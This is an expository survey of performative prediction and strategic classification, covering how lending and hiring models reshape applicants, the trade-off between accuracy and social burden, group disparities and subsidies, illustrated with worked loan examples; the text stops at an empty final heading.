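# When a deployed model changes people's data: harm to the population, and gains shared with the modeller

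## How a deployed model changes the people it is used on

A predictive model that informs decisions about people can change those people, and therefore the data it predicts. The study of this feedback is called performative prediction. For example, a bank might train a model on its past borrowers and find that people with more open credit lines repay more often. Once the bank lends on that basis, some applicants open extra credit lines to improve their chances. The number of credit lines then predicts repayment less well, and the bank's predictions get worse.

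A model can change applicants even if they do nothing strategic. If a lender charges a higher interest rate when it predicts a high risk of default, the larger payments can cause the default. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast this self-fulfilling prediction with hospital models that predict which patients will soon be readmitted. A high-risk prediction can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, which makes the prediction wrong and leaves the patient better off. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, find both the interest-rate effect and the strategic one in the same bank. They think the strategic effect is harder to fix because customers who rearrange their finances undo the correlations the model learned, whereas the bank could address the interest-rate effect by making its predictions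 depend on the rate it charges.

The example of the bank with the credit lines comes from *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021). The paper's algorithm is designed for the modeller, meaning whoever trains and deploys the model and chooses it for their own goal. It estimates how the population, the people about whom the model predicts or decides, will have shifted once it settles under a given model. It then searches for the model with the lowest loss after that shift. In their closing remarks on societal impact, Izzo, Ying and Zou say that when the data are people, the modeller is trying to get them to act in whatever way is simplest to predict, which may not be the way that serves them best.

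They add that such optimisation can, in some cases, maximise a negative externality, meaning harm to people other than the one who decides. But the same power over the data could also bring about a population that suits both the modeller and the people in it. They support the first claim with a theorem by other researchers, but give no theorem or example for the second. They don't specify when each outcome occurs, or for whom.

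Research on strategic classification, which studies how people change their features to get a better decision, usually treats the applicant as the manipulator. Izzo and colleagues instead describe the bank as manipulating the data distribution. It does so by choosing a rule that determines which changes are worthwhile for applicants, without altering anyone's file.

### What the modeller optimises

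Write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map, D(θ), gives for each model the data that the population produces once that model is in use, features and outcomes together. The data that result from one particular model are its induced distribution. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on one person's data z, the performative risk is the model's expected loss on the distribution it induces itself:

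PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The model appears twice in this formula, once in the loss and once in the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use that to separate two ways of doing well. Let φ be the model now in use, and let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the expected loss of a new model θ on the data that φ brought about. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

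A modeller can lower the first term by fitting current data better, which is ordinary learning. The modeller can lower the bracketed term by moving the population to a distribution that is easier to predict or more profitable, which is steering.

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all available models. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of all models on the data that its own deployment produces, so a modeller who retrains on fresh data has no reason to change it. The modeller can easily check stability from those data but not optimality, because data gathered under one model do not in general show how the population would behave under another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

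Suppose a lender's applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each applicant's score initially equals her probability of repaying. A loan is worth 1 to her. Raising her score by 0.2 costs 1, and smaller increases cost proportionately less, but raising it doesn't change her probability of repaying. Each applicant makes her best response, the change to her features that maximizes her benefit minus the cost of the change.

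If nobody reacted, the lender would make the fewest mistakes by lending to applicants who score 0.5 or above. This cut-off is the non-strategic threshold, τ0, and its error rate would be 25%. But applicants do react. Everyone with a score between 0.3 and 0.5 pays to raise it to 0.5, which increases the error rate to 29%. Only 40% of these applicants repay, so a lender who retrains will raise the cut-off slightly, applicants will follow, and the lender will raise it again. This can stop at 0.6, where the applicants who pay to reach the cut-off start with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Half of them repay, so the lender has no reason to move the cut-off again, and it stays at 0.6 with an error rate of 26%.

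A lender who thinks ahead goes straight to 0.7. Only applicants with true scores of at least 0.5 now find the climb worth paying for, and the error rate is back at 25%. This is the optimal model, or the anticipating threshold, τ*. (It happens to be stable too, which optimal models in general need not be.)

Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 is a case of pure steering, because the whole gain comes from applicants changing in response. On the data that the 0.5 cut-off produced, a 0.7 cut-off would also get 29% of cases wrong. Applicants with scores between 0.5 and 0.7 would have got the loan without spending anything under the lower cut-off, but now spend up to the loan's full value to qualify. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) proves that this trade-off holds for a broad class of costs.

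In a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, the modeller commits to a rule and the population then responds to it. A modeller who predicts that response and chooses the best rule given it arrives at the optimal model. In a simultaneous game, neither side commits first, and a Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is the best response to the other. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) points out that stable models correspond closely to these equilibria.

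They use "standard microfoundations" to mean the assumption that everybody knows the rule exactly and best-responds to it. The example of the invented lender depends on this assumption throughout. Milli and colleagues also use it, but call it a strong assumption to make about real people.

### Gaming and improvement

None of the invented lender's applicants became more likely to repay. They were gaming the model, which means changing their features to get a better decision without changing the outcome the model predicts. Improvement means changing features in a way that also makes the true outcome better. Whether a change is gaming or improvement depends on what causes the outcome, and Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) treat it as a causal question in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*.

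Their running example is a software company that favours job applicants with many contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more in response to the rule will improve. If skill leads people to contribute, but contributing teaches them nothing, applicants who respond in the same way will not improve. The company's records could look the same in both cases. A feature is causal if changing it changes the true outcome, and people can improve only by changing causal features.

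Miller and colleagues measure the improvement that a rule f produces as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y],

where Y is the true outcome and the second term is its average had nobody adapted. They say that a rule incentivises improvement if I(f) is positive and that it incentivises gaming otherwise. This is a label for the rule as a whole. They define the same difference for a person with features x, written I(f; x), and it can be negative for some people under a rule whose average is positive.

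They also concede that "gaming" implies a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system. An applicant who opens a second credit card because a flawed score would otherwise exclude her is gaming in the technical sense, but she may not be doing anything wrong, and a rule that stops her may not make the world better.

### Four yardsticks

The literature has no single measure of how a population fares. Four measures do most of the work.

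Social burden, which Milli and colleagues introduced, is the average minimum cost that truly qualified people would have to pay for the model to accept them:

B(f) = E[lowest c(x, x′) such that f(x′) = 1, given that y = 1].

Here c(x, x′) is the cost of moving from features x to features x′, and y = 1 means that a person is qualified. The burden is zero when the model accepts every qualified person as they are, and positive if any of them have to change something. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) applies this measure to recourse, the advice that rejected applicants get on what to change.

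People's utility net of cost takes in the benefit as well. A person who moves from x to x′ gets

u = f(x′) − c(x, x′),

with the value of acceptance set to 1, and the population's figure is the average over everyone's best response. The two measures can differ sharply for one person. Under the invented lender's 0.7 cut-off, an applicant with a score of 0.3 who would in fact repay needs to spend 2 to get a loan worth 1. She stays put. Her net utility is 0, while the burden includes the full 2. Milli and colleagues prefer burden because it holds whatever people actually do, whereas the utility figure means something only if they really respond optimally. The price of that choice is that burden leaves out what the loan is worth to them.

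Improvement in true outcomes is I(f) again. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning*, write it with a function h(x), the probability that someone with features x is qualified:

IMP(f) = E[h(x′) − h(x)].

They pair it with safety, which registers only the losses:

SF(f) = E[min{h(x′) − h(x), 0}].

Safety is never above zero, and it equals zero when nobody's outcome gets worse. Both formulas hold h fixed, so a person's prospects change only when her features change. The formulas therefore do not account for a default caused by the lender's own interest rate, unless the rate is one of the features.

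Xie and Zhang doubt that burden is a suitable measure when people can improve, since effort that leaves someone better qualified is not necessarily a burden. They instead measure how far the model underrates people's present qualifications. They show that a model can optimise this measure, the modeller's accuracy and the population's improvement at the same time only under restrictive conditions.

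Whether a model helps or harms a person can depend on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose a lender makes loans conditional on a money-management course. The course costs one applicant 0.4 and raises her probability of repaying from 0.5 to 0.8, and the loan is worth 1 to her. She takes the course and gets the loan. She is 0.6 better off if the lender would otherwise have refused her, but 0.4 worse off if it would have accepted her without the course.

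| Yardstick | Lender would have refused her | Lender would have accepted her anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of qualifying (what burden measures) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Change in her utility net of cost | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Change in her probability of repaying | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Loss of safety | none | none |

In both columns, the condition succeeds on improvement and safety and places a burden of 0.4 on her, so she ends up with 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Her net gain is 0.6 in the column where the alternative was worth 0 to her, but −0.4 in the column where it was worth 1.

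None of the four formulas includes what the better outcome is worth to the applicant. If she defaults, she may lose her car or her access to later credit. If a rise of 0.3 in her chance of repaying is worth more than 0.4 to her, she is better off even where the lender would have accepted her anyway. That value would have to be estimated from evidence about borrowers' lives, which the model does not include.

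### What the comparison is with

The lender cannot tell the two columns of the table apart afterwards, because it observes the same course, loan and repayment in both. Judging the rule therefore requires a baseline, a stated account of what would have happened otherwise, and authors choose different baselines.

Miller and colleagues compare outcomes with those of a population that never adapted. This shows whether people improved, but not whether having to improve left them better off. Milli and colleagues compare rules with the non-strategic threshold, which suits measuring the burden on people when a modeller starts to guard against gaming. It works less well for a lender that used to refuse everyone, because even a demanding rule then gives people a chance at a loan that they didn't have before. A third option is to compare the result with an ideal allocation, in which exactly the people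 who would benefit get the service, though almost any real rule looks poor by that standard.

The timing of an evaluation also matters, because populations adjust slowly. In one of the simulations by Izzo and colleagues, the starting population takes 64 rounds to lose 99% of its influence. At that pace, a check after ten rounds would show only about half of the eventual change. An early evaluation of a lending rule could miss most of the improvement or harm the rule will bring.

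### Gains on average and gains for everyone

A population's average can stay level while its members move far in opposite directions. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (Burke, Jamison and colleagues, 2022) found this in a field study of credit-builder loans, which people take out largely to build a payment record and so improve their credit score. The researchers randomised which consumers were encouraged to take out a loan. On average, the loans had no effect on credit scores.

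That null result was an average of large effects that cancelled out. In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, people who already had loans at the start fared worse, and people without loans fared better. Those with loans fell behind on their existing debts, which suggests that one more monthly payment overstretched them. The study shows that trying to look more creditworthy can leave a borrower less creditworthy. It does not show the effect of any particular scoring rule, because it tested a financial product and not a lender's choice of model.

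The same point holds in theory for rules that a well-meaning modeller designs. Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, consider a modeller who wants only to maximise the population's total improvement. People do not see the rule, so they infer what they can from the experience of peers in their own group. In one of the paper's examples, only the second of two features affects true quality. The rule that maximises total improvement puts a negative weight on the first feature, because of how one group reads the rule and how hard it finds each change. The other group can detect only that negative weight, so its members lower the first feature. The easiest way for them to do so also lowers the second feature, and their true quality falls below what it would have been if nobody had reacted. On the example's numbers, the group that benefits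 gains about 13 units for each unit the other group loses.

Bechavod and colleagues call a rule harmless to a group if the group's improvement is not negative. This do-no-harm test is stricter than requiring a positive total improvement. When people within a group respond differently, it is looser than safety in Xie and Zhang's sense, because some of them can still end up worse off.

In *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, Bong (2026) calculates how far these aims conflict when a lender must choose one cut-off. The lender offers a subsidised credit-building programme that helps some applicants and harms others, and it admits those whose predicted benefit exceeds the cut-off. Applicants can inflate the prediction without changing the programme's effect on them, for instance by becoming an authorised user on someone else's well-established credit card. In Bong's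 numerical example, one group can inflate its predicted benefit by up to 0.90, while the other can inflate it by only 0.35 because such steps are harder for its members.

A lender who wants to be sure of admitting nobody whom the programme would harm has to set the cut-off at 0.90, which excludes members of the second group whose true benefit is below 0.55. If the lender instead maximises total benefit, and the groups are equally large with true benefits evenly spread over the relevant range, Bong's formula gives a cut-off of 0.625. The lender then admits members of the first group whom the programme harms by up to 0.275 and excludes members of the second who would have gained by up to 0.275. The best cut-off can be different again if the aim is to keep the worse-off group as close as possible to its own ideal.

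Separate cut-offs of 0.90 and 0.35 would remove the conflict, since each group would get exactly the admissions that benefit it. But the lender would need to know how much each group can inflate its predictions, and be free to treat the groups differently. Bechavod and colleagues note that regulation often requires one rule for everybody.

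## Why guarding against gaming costs qualified people more

The invented lender recovered its accuracy, but applicants who would otherwise have got the loan without changing their features had to change them. Milli and colleagues prove that whenever the costs of changing features follow a certain pattern, any rule that is more accurate after gaming than the non-strategic threshold also places a higher social burden on qualified people.

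### The proof

Let ℓ(x) be the outcome likelihood, the probability that someone with features x is qualified. Milli and colleagues assume that people can move to features with the same or a lower likelihood at no cost, but that moving to a higher likelihood has a cost, which is greater the higher the target and the lower the starting point. Their intuition is that repaying loans is harder than going bankrupt. Features therefore affect costs only through ℓ, so two sets of features with the same likelihood cost the same to reach and are equally good starting points.

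Every yes-or-no rule then has the same effect as a cut-off on likelihood. Suppose a bank accepts an arbitrary set of features, and τ is the lowest likelihood among them. Applicants below τ who want the loan will aim for accepted features with likelihood τ, because anything higher costs more. Applicants above τ whose current features the bank would reject can move down to those same accepted features at no cost. The bank therefore accepts the same people, at the same cost to them, as if it had accepted everyone at τ or above.

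Accepting someone improves expected accuracy if her likelihood of being qualified is above 0.5 and reduces it if below, which is why τ0 is 0.5. Once people react, a cut-off of 0.5 admits everyone above 0.5, plus those below it who find it worthwhile to change their data to reach it. A lower cut-off would only add people who are even less likely to be qualified. Raising the cut-off excludes the least likely first, so accuracy improves until nobody below 0.5 gets in, then falls as people above 0.5 are excluded too. Accuracy is highest at the anticipating threshold, τ*, which is at or above τ0. With continuous costs, τ* is the highest cut-off that someone at exactly 0.5 would still find worth reaching.

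Raising the cut-off never lowers the burden, because a higher cut-off is at least as hard to reach from any starting point. If raising it changes accuracy, the burden strictly rises, because some people get in under the lower cut-off but not the higher one, which must therefore be harder for them to reach. Milli and colleagues assume that everyone has some chance of being qualified, so some of these people are qualified and count towards the burden.

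The theorem follows because no cut-off below τ0 is more accurate than τ0, so any more accurate rule must have a higher cut-off and therefore a higher burden. This leaves the modeller to choose a cut-off from τ0 to τ*. Above τ*, accuracy falls while burden keeps rising, which is worse for both sides. The right choice within the range depends on how much weight the burden should get in each case.

### A worked loan example

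Suppose that applicants' likelihoods of repaying are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that a loan is worth 1 to each of them, and that raising one's apparent likelihood by d costs 4d. Nobody will pay more than 1, so nobody climbs more than 0.25. With a cut-off of τ, the lender accepts everyone whose true likelihood is at least a = τ − 0.25, and its accuracy is

½ + a − a².

Half of all applicants would repay, and these qualified applicants are more common at high likelihoods (their density at ℓ is 2ℓ). Each of them below the cut-off would have to pay 4(τ − ℓ) to reach it. The social burden is therefore

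B(τ) = ∫ 4(τ − ℓ) · 2ℓ dℓ, from 0 to τ, = 4τ³/3.

Average utility over all applicants, qualified or not, is 1.125 − τ. A share 1 − τ of them get the loan without changing anything. Another quarter move up to the cut-off and keep half of the loan's value on average, which adds 0.125.

| Cut-off | Accuracy | Social burden | Average utility net of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (τ0) | 68.75% | 0.167 | 0.625 |
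| 0.625 | 73.4% | 0.326 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 (τ*) | 75% | 0.5625 | 0.375 |
| 0.875 | 73.4% | 0.893 | 0.25 |

At τ* the lender accepts exactly the applicants whose true likelihood is at least 0.5, so it is as accurate as it would be if nobody could game. Compared with τ0, accuracy rises by 6.25 percentage points, but the burden more than triples and applicants' average utility falls by two fifths.

Half of that lost utility falls on applicants between 0.25 and 0.5, who could game their way to a loan under the lower cut-off and no longer can. The other half falls on applicants between 0.5 and 0.75, who used to get the loan without gaming and now spend half its value, on average, to reach the higher cut-off.

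As the cut-off approaches τ*, accuracy barely improves while burden rises fastest. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.625 gives the lender three quarters of the possible gain in accuracy for two fifths of the burden added by going all the way to τ*. A cut-off of 0.875 can be ruled out because 0.625 is just as accurate with little more than a third of the burden.

The interval also contains the Nash equilibria, the cut-offs that a modeller has no reason to change given how people have responded. Milli and colleagues show that these form their own interval, ending at τ*, if costs are continuous and there are people at every likelihood. A cut-off is a Nash equilibrium when at least half of the people who change their data to reach it are qualified, since otherwise the modeller would do better to reject them.

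In the loan example, the climbers' average likelihood is τ − 0.125, so the Nash cut-offs run from 0.625 to 0.75. All of them except τ* impose a lower burden than τ* does. Other researchers had already preferred Nash solutions, arguing that real people do not respond optimally, and Milli and colleagues offer the lower burden as a second reason. However, a lender in the model who can commit to a rule has no reason to choose a lower cut-off, because the lender's accuracy is highest at τ*.

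### What happens when the premises change

The theorem assumes that people never change whether they are qualified by changing their data. If they did, part of the burden would come from effort that improves outcomes, and Milli and colleagues accept that the burden might then be justified.

A second premise is that everyone responds optimally to the rule. Jagadeesan and colleagues find that the most accurate cut-off and its burden are both lower if people perceive the rule imprecisely, or if some don't react at all. Suppose half of the applicants in the loan example never adapt. The most accurate cut-off is then 0.625. A lender who wrongly expects everyone to game and chooses 0.75 will be right in 71.9% of cases, which is no better than at 0.5. The burden will still be more than three times as high as at 0.5, because it depends on the cut-off and not on how many people adapt.

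This mistake is most likely soon after a rule comes into use, before people have learned how to game it. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's recommendation algorithms. Such knowledge takes time to spread, and a modeller can't easily predict how long.

The proof also treats merit as one-dimensional and assumes that equally qualified people find it equally hard to raise their scores. If the same increase is harder for some groups, the burden falls unevenly. These differences can even reverse the direction in which a foresighted modeller moves the cut-off. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study people who differ both in the quality that the modeller wants to measure and in their ability to game. A high score can then come from either quality or gaming ability, and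 no cut-off can separate the two.

Frankel and Kartik's modeller sets a graded reward, such as a credit limit, that rises with a person's score at a rate β. People raise their scores in proportion to β. A modeller who keeps refitting the rule to new data might settle at β = 0.7, while one who anticipates the response and can commit to a rule might choose 0.6. The lower rate weakens the incentive to game, which makes the scores more informative. In the version of the model where people best-respond, the cost of gaming is proportional to β², so it falls by about a quarter in this example. Foresight improves accuracy and saves people effort, although the modeller cares only about accuracy.

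With several features, a more accurate rule can also place a lower burden on qualified people than a less accurate one. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let a modeller announce several possible rules and privately choose which one to use, so people who want to be certain of acceptance must satisfy them all. In their model, the effort of changing features depends on how far people move them, and not on outcome likelihood alone.

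In one simulation with two features, a fully disclosed rule trained to resist gaming was 88.4% accurate. When the modeller announced three rules, accuracy rose to 99.2% and the burden fell. The burden was still no lower than under the unguarded rule alone, which was 62.9% accurate, because the unguarded rule was the one actually in use and Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that announcing more rules can never reduce the burden. This example weakens the claim that maximum accuracy requires maximum burden, but guarding against gaming still added to the burden.

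A less obvious assumption is that the rule gives a definite yes or no. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) drops this assumption and lets the modeller accept people with some probability. In the loan example, the lender could accept everyone at 0.5 or above and hold a lottery for those between 0.25 and 0.5, with the chance of acceptance rising steadily from 0 to 1 across that range.

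An applicant at 0.4 would have reached the 0.5 cut-off at a cost of 0.4, for a net gain of 0.6. Under the lottery, she has a 60% chance of the loan at no cost, which is worth the same to her if she cares only about the average result. She has no reason to move up, because each step would cost as much as the extra chance is worth. The lender now turns her away 40% of the time, which helps raise its accuracy from 68.75% to 72.9%. No applicant's expected utility changes.

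The lottery is a direct exception to the trade-off, but it works only if the lender can commit to it. Once applicants stop gaming, the lender can see their true likelihoods and would be more accurate if it dropped the lottery and rejected everyone below 0.5. Braverman and Garg prove that any randomised rule more accurate than the best yes-or-no rule gives the modeller this incentive to abandon it. The law may also rule out a lottery by requiring the lender to treat identical applicants identically. Braverman and Garg suggest using noisier features instead, which add randomness without requiring such a commitment.

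### Costs that nobody pays

Social burden includes costs that people would never choose to bear, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge in another version of their paper. For qualified people who change their data to be accepted, the burden is the money or effort they spend. For those who find the change too costly, it is a "hypothetical cost" that keeps them out.

In the loan example, the two parts of the burden are equal at τ0, at 0.083 each. At τ*, qualified applicants actually spend 0.146 on average, and the other 0.417 is hypothetical. More than four fifths of the increase in burden is therefore hypothetical. Qualified applicants are still harmed, since the share who go without a loan rises from about 6% to 25%. But the hypothetical costs overstate that harm, because an applicant who goes without the loan loses at most the 1 it is worth. Hikri and Rosenfeld use the measure but also call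 its costs theoretical.

Milli and colleagues prefer to measure burden because it doesn't depend on how people respond, but they point out that the theorem also holds for people's utility, which falls where burden would rise. In the loan example, the average utility of qualified applicants does fall, from 0.854 at τ0 to 0.604 at τ*, and this measure includes no hypothetical costs.

The main measure leaves out unqualified people because defaulting on a loan can do them lasting harm, so making loans easier for them to get may not help them. The theorem also holds when the measure includes everyone. The choice among these measures therefore affects the size of the trade-off but not its direction.

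Braverman and Garg propose a measure called the cost of strategy, which counts only the effort that qualified people actually make. They argue that when qualified people sit far below the cut-off, the cause may be features that represent them badly rather than the guard against gaming. That is a fair point, but a weakness of their measure is that it would be zero if the cut-off were so high that nobody tried to reach it.

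They deal with this by subtracting the cost of strategy from accuracy, so wrongly rejecting qualified people lowers the score. In the loan example, τ* scores 0.677 and τ0 scores 0.646, and the best cut-off lies between τ0 and τ*, at about 0.69. Someone who accepts the theorem can therefore still think some guarding is worthwhile.

### When wasted effort carries information

Economists studied a similar kind of waste long before strategic classification. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) describes an employer who can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Workers in one group each produce 1, and workers in the other each produce 2. Education adds nothing to what anyone produces, and y units of it cost a worker in the first group y but a worker in the second only y/2.

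Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers get no education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive ones get y* units if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any y* between 1 and 2. The employer then identifies every worker correctly and has no reason to change its beliefs. The signal works because education costs the more productive workers less. If it cost everyone the same, all workers would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

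The separation can still leave everyone worse off. If the groups are equally large and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average product of 1.5. With y* = 1.2, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive ones get 1.4, which is their wage of 2 minus 0.6 in education costs. But if only a fifth of workers are in the more productive group, the wage without signalling is 1.2, so those workers gain from signalling. Spence writes that raising y* further within its range improves the sorting "not one bit" and only uses up resources.

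The anticipating threshold sorts people in the same way. At τ* in the loan example, only applicants with at least a 50% chance of repaying find it worthwhile to climb to the cut-off, so the lender learns something from who makes the climb, though climbing makes nobody more creditworthy. In Spence's model, every requirement between 1 and 2 sorts equally well, so the lowest is best because it burdens people least. But between τ0 and τ*, each rise in the cut-off improves the sorting, so the question is whether the improvement justifies the added burden.

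Spence concedes that sorting has social value if it puts the right people in the right jobs. A lender's accuracy can have social value too, for instance if fewer defaults keep interest rates down. Moving from τ0 to τ* leaves applicants worse off by 0.25 each on average and prevents one mistake for every 16 applicants. That is a net gain only if preventing a mistake is worth more than four times what a loan is worth to an applicant.

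*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) gives evidence that able people can lose when a signal that takes effort to send disappears. It studies coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Before AI tools made writing easy, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. The paper fits a model to data from that period and uses it to simulate a market where proposals take no effort to write and reveal nothing.

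In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Workers no longer put any effort into writing, yet their total surplus (what they gain from the market after costs) falls by 4%, partly because they now compete harder on price. Employers' surplus hardly changes. If we counted only the effort of applying, workers would appear better off.

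Employers in the simulation have no new signal to replace the old one, but in practice they may find one. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied a large online labour platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. After the tool was introduced, the correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the applicant got a callback fell by 52%. Employers turned instead to workers' job histories, which take newcomers longer to build than a letter takes to write.

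## Who bears the cost, and what unchecked gaming costs

The trade-off between accuracy and burden covers all qualified people as one group. Milli and colleagues also study how the burden is divided between two groups, A and B. They define the social gap, G(τ), as the average burden that a cut-off τ places on qualified members of group B minus the average burden it places on qualified members of group A. A positive gap means that qualified members of group B would, on average, bear a larger burden to be accepted.

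### Lower scores

One source of a gap is that group B's qualified members start with lower scores. Let F_A(ℓ) be the share of group A's qualified members whose outcome likelihood is ℓ or less, and F_B(ℓ) the same share for group B. Milli and colleagues call group B disadvantaged in features if F_B(ℓ) is larger than F_A(ℓ) at every likelihood between 0 and 1. If raising one's likelihood by d costs everyone αd, their formula for the gap becomes

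G(τ) = α ∫ [F_B(ℓ) − F_A(ℓ)] dℓ, from 0 to τ.

The difference in brackets is always positive, so a gap exists at any cut-off, and raising the cut-off widens it. The proof also covers nonlinear costs, as long as a head start saves people at least as much under a high cut-off as under a low one.

Group B can have lower scores without being less qualified. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer who counts grammatical errors in job applications because careless applicants make more of them. Careful applicants who are not native speakers also make errors, so the model gives them a lower likelihood of being qualified than equally careful native speakers.

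### Higher costs

A gap can also arise between groups with identical scores if changing features is harder for one of them. Wealthy social media users can buy followers, for instance, while others have to attract them. If every change costs group B κ times as much as group A, group B's burden is κ times as large, and so

G(τ) = (κ − 1) × group A's burden.

Suppose half of the applicants in the loan example belong to group B, and κ = 2. Raising one's apparent likelihood by d still costs 4d in group A but 8d in group B, so nobody in group B will raise theirs by more than 0.125. The most accurate cut-off would be 0.75 for group A alone and 0.625 for group B alone. A lender who has to use one cut-off for both groups does best at 0.6875, halfway between the two.

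| Cut-off | Burden on A | Burden on B | Social gap | Qualified members of A without a loan | Qualified members of B without a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 6% | 14% |
| 0.6875 | 0.433 | 0.867 | 0.433 | 19% | 32% |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 1.125 | 0.5625 | 25% | 39% |

Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6875 to guard against gaming makes the social gap 2.6 times as large. Much of that increase is hypothetical costs. If we compare the utility of the two groups' qualified members instead, the gap grows only from 0.047 to 0.070. Milli and colleagues note that a gap in utility is never negative but does not have to grow with the cut-off. If nobody can reach the cut-off, both groups get nothing and the gap is zero.

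### The credit score study

Milli and colleagues illustrate both results with 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled from 0 to 100. They count a borrower as defaulting if she was at least 90 days late on any account during the following 18 to 24 months. Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers across the whole range of scores. A lender who raises the cut-off would therefore put it further out of reach for creditworthy Black borrowers than for creditworthy white ones.

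Milli and colleagues did not measure costs in this study. They assume that each extra point costs the same amount, α, and calculate the gap for several values of α. For each value, the gap grows as the cut-off rises, as the theorem guarantees when the scores differ in this way and costs are linear. Doubling α doubles the gap, so the data support a conclusion about the gap's direction but not its size. The study also contains no evidence on how many borrowers try to raise their scores.

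A second calculation assumes that each point is harder for Black borrowers to gain than for white borrowers, and the gap then grows faster. Milli and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that people can reduce their debts by earning more, and that lower wages make this harder for Black borrowers. The example fits their model awkwardly, because someone who pays off debt from higher earnings has probably become more likely to repay, whereas the theorem covers only changes that leave the likelihood of repayment unchanged.

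### Whom the modeller's mistakes favour

Unequal costs also affect which people the modeller wrongly accepts or rejects. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies a modeller who knows what gaming costs each of two groups, A and B, but must publish one rule for both. People are qualified if their original score reaches their group's true threshold, which can be lower for group B to allow for social and historical factors that have held its scores down. The same increase in score costs members of group B at least as much as members of group A.

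If everyone belonged to group A, the modeller could avoid all mistakes by setting the cut-off at the highest score that a barely qualified person would find worth reaching. The same method works for group B, but gives a cut-off that is no higher and usually lower. With a cut-off between these two, the modeller accepts some unqualified members of group A and rejects some qualified members of group B, but makes no other mistakes. A cut-off outside this range only adds mistakes, so the modeller stays within it however they weight the two kinds of mistake. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for several features when costs are linear.

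The loan example shows the same pattern. With a cutoff of 0.6875, the lender accepts members of group A whose likelihood of repaying is as low as 0.4375 and rejects members of group B whose likelihood is as high as 0.5625. Its decisions are 74.6% accurate for both groups, so comparing accuracy would not reveal that its mistakes favour group A.

Whether each further point on the score costs more or less than the last can determine which group the modeller misclassifies. Hu and colleagues consider two equally large groups with evenly spread scores, where one group's costs are proportional to the other's and the modeller weighs both kinds of mistake equally. If each further point costs less than the last, the best cut-off classifies everyone in group B correctly but accepts some unqualified members of group A. If each further point costs more, the best cut-off classifies everyone in group A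 correctly but rejects some qualified members of group B.

### How a subsidy can hurt the people who receive it

Hu and colleagues show that trying to remedy this by paying part of group B's costs can leave both groups worse off, because the modeller can respond by raising the cut-off.

In the main example, people are qualified at an original score of 0.4 in group A and 0.3 in group B. Without a subsidy, the modeller sets the cut-off at 0.398, which classifies group B perfectly but lets in unqualified members of group A who started at 0.272 or above. If the modeller can pay a share of group B's costs, its best choice is to pay 44% and raise the cut-off to 0.546. This classifies group A perfectly but shuts out qualified members of group B who started between 0.3 and 0.348.

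Without the subsidy, a member of group B who starts at 0.36 pays 0.37 to reach the cut-off. With the subsidy, the cut-off is so much higher that she pays 0.93, even though the modeller covers 44% of the total cost. Members of group A face the higher cut-off without any help, and the unqualified ones are no longer accepted. Nobody in either group gains, but the modeller's error rate falls from 6.4% to 2.4%, which in this example is worth the cost of the subsidy.

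The subsidy has this effect because it makes the groups more alike in their ability to game, so a single strict cut-off makes fewer mistakes. Hu and colleagues say the harm does not always arise, and that a modeller can prevent it by keeping the classification the same when introducing the subsidy. This condition is hard to meet for a modeller who pays the subsidy only to improve accuracy, because the improvement comes from a stricter cut-off.

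The result also depends on what the subsidy pays for. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) considers subsidies for recourse that leave the cost of manipulation unchanged. As the subsidy increases, the social cost to both groups and the difference between them approach zero, because a full subsidy covers the whole cost of recourse. This calculation holds the available recourse fixed, whereas Hu and colleagues let the modeller change the rule in response.

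Requiring the modeller to treat groups more equally can backfire too. A rule trained to equalise acceptance rates can end up with a larger gap between groups than an unconstrained rule, because advantaged people game it more. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds on this earlier finding with a model in which hiding the fairness requirement leads the modeller to accept fewer qualified people and makes both groups spend more on changing their features.

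### What gaming does to other applicants

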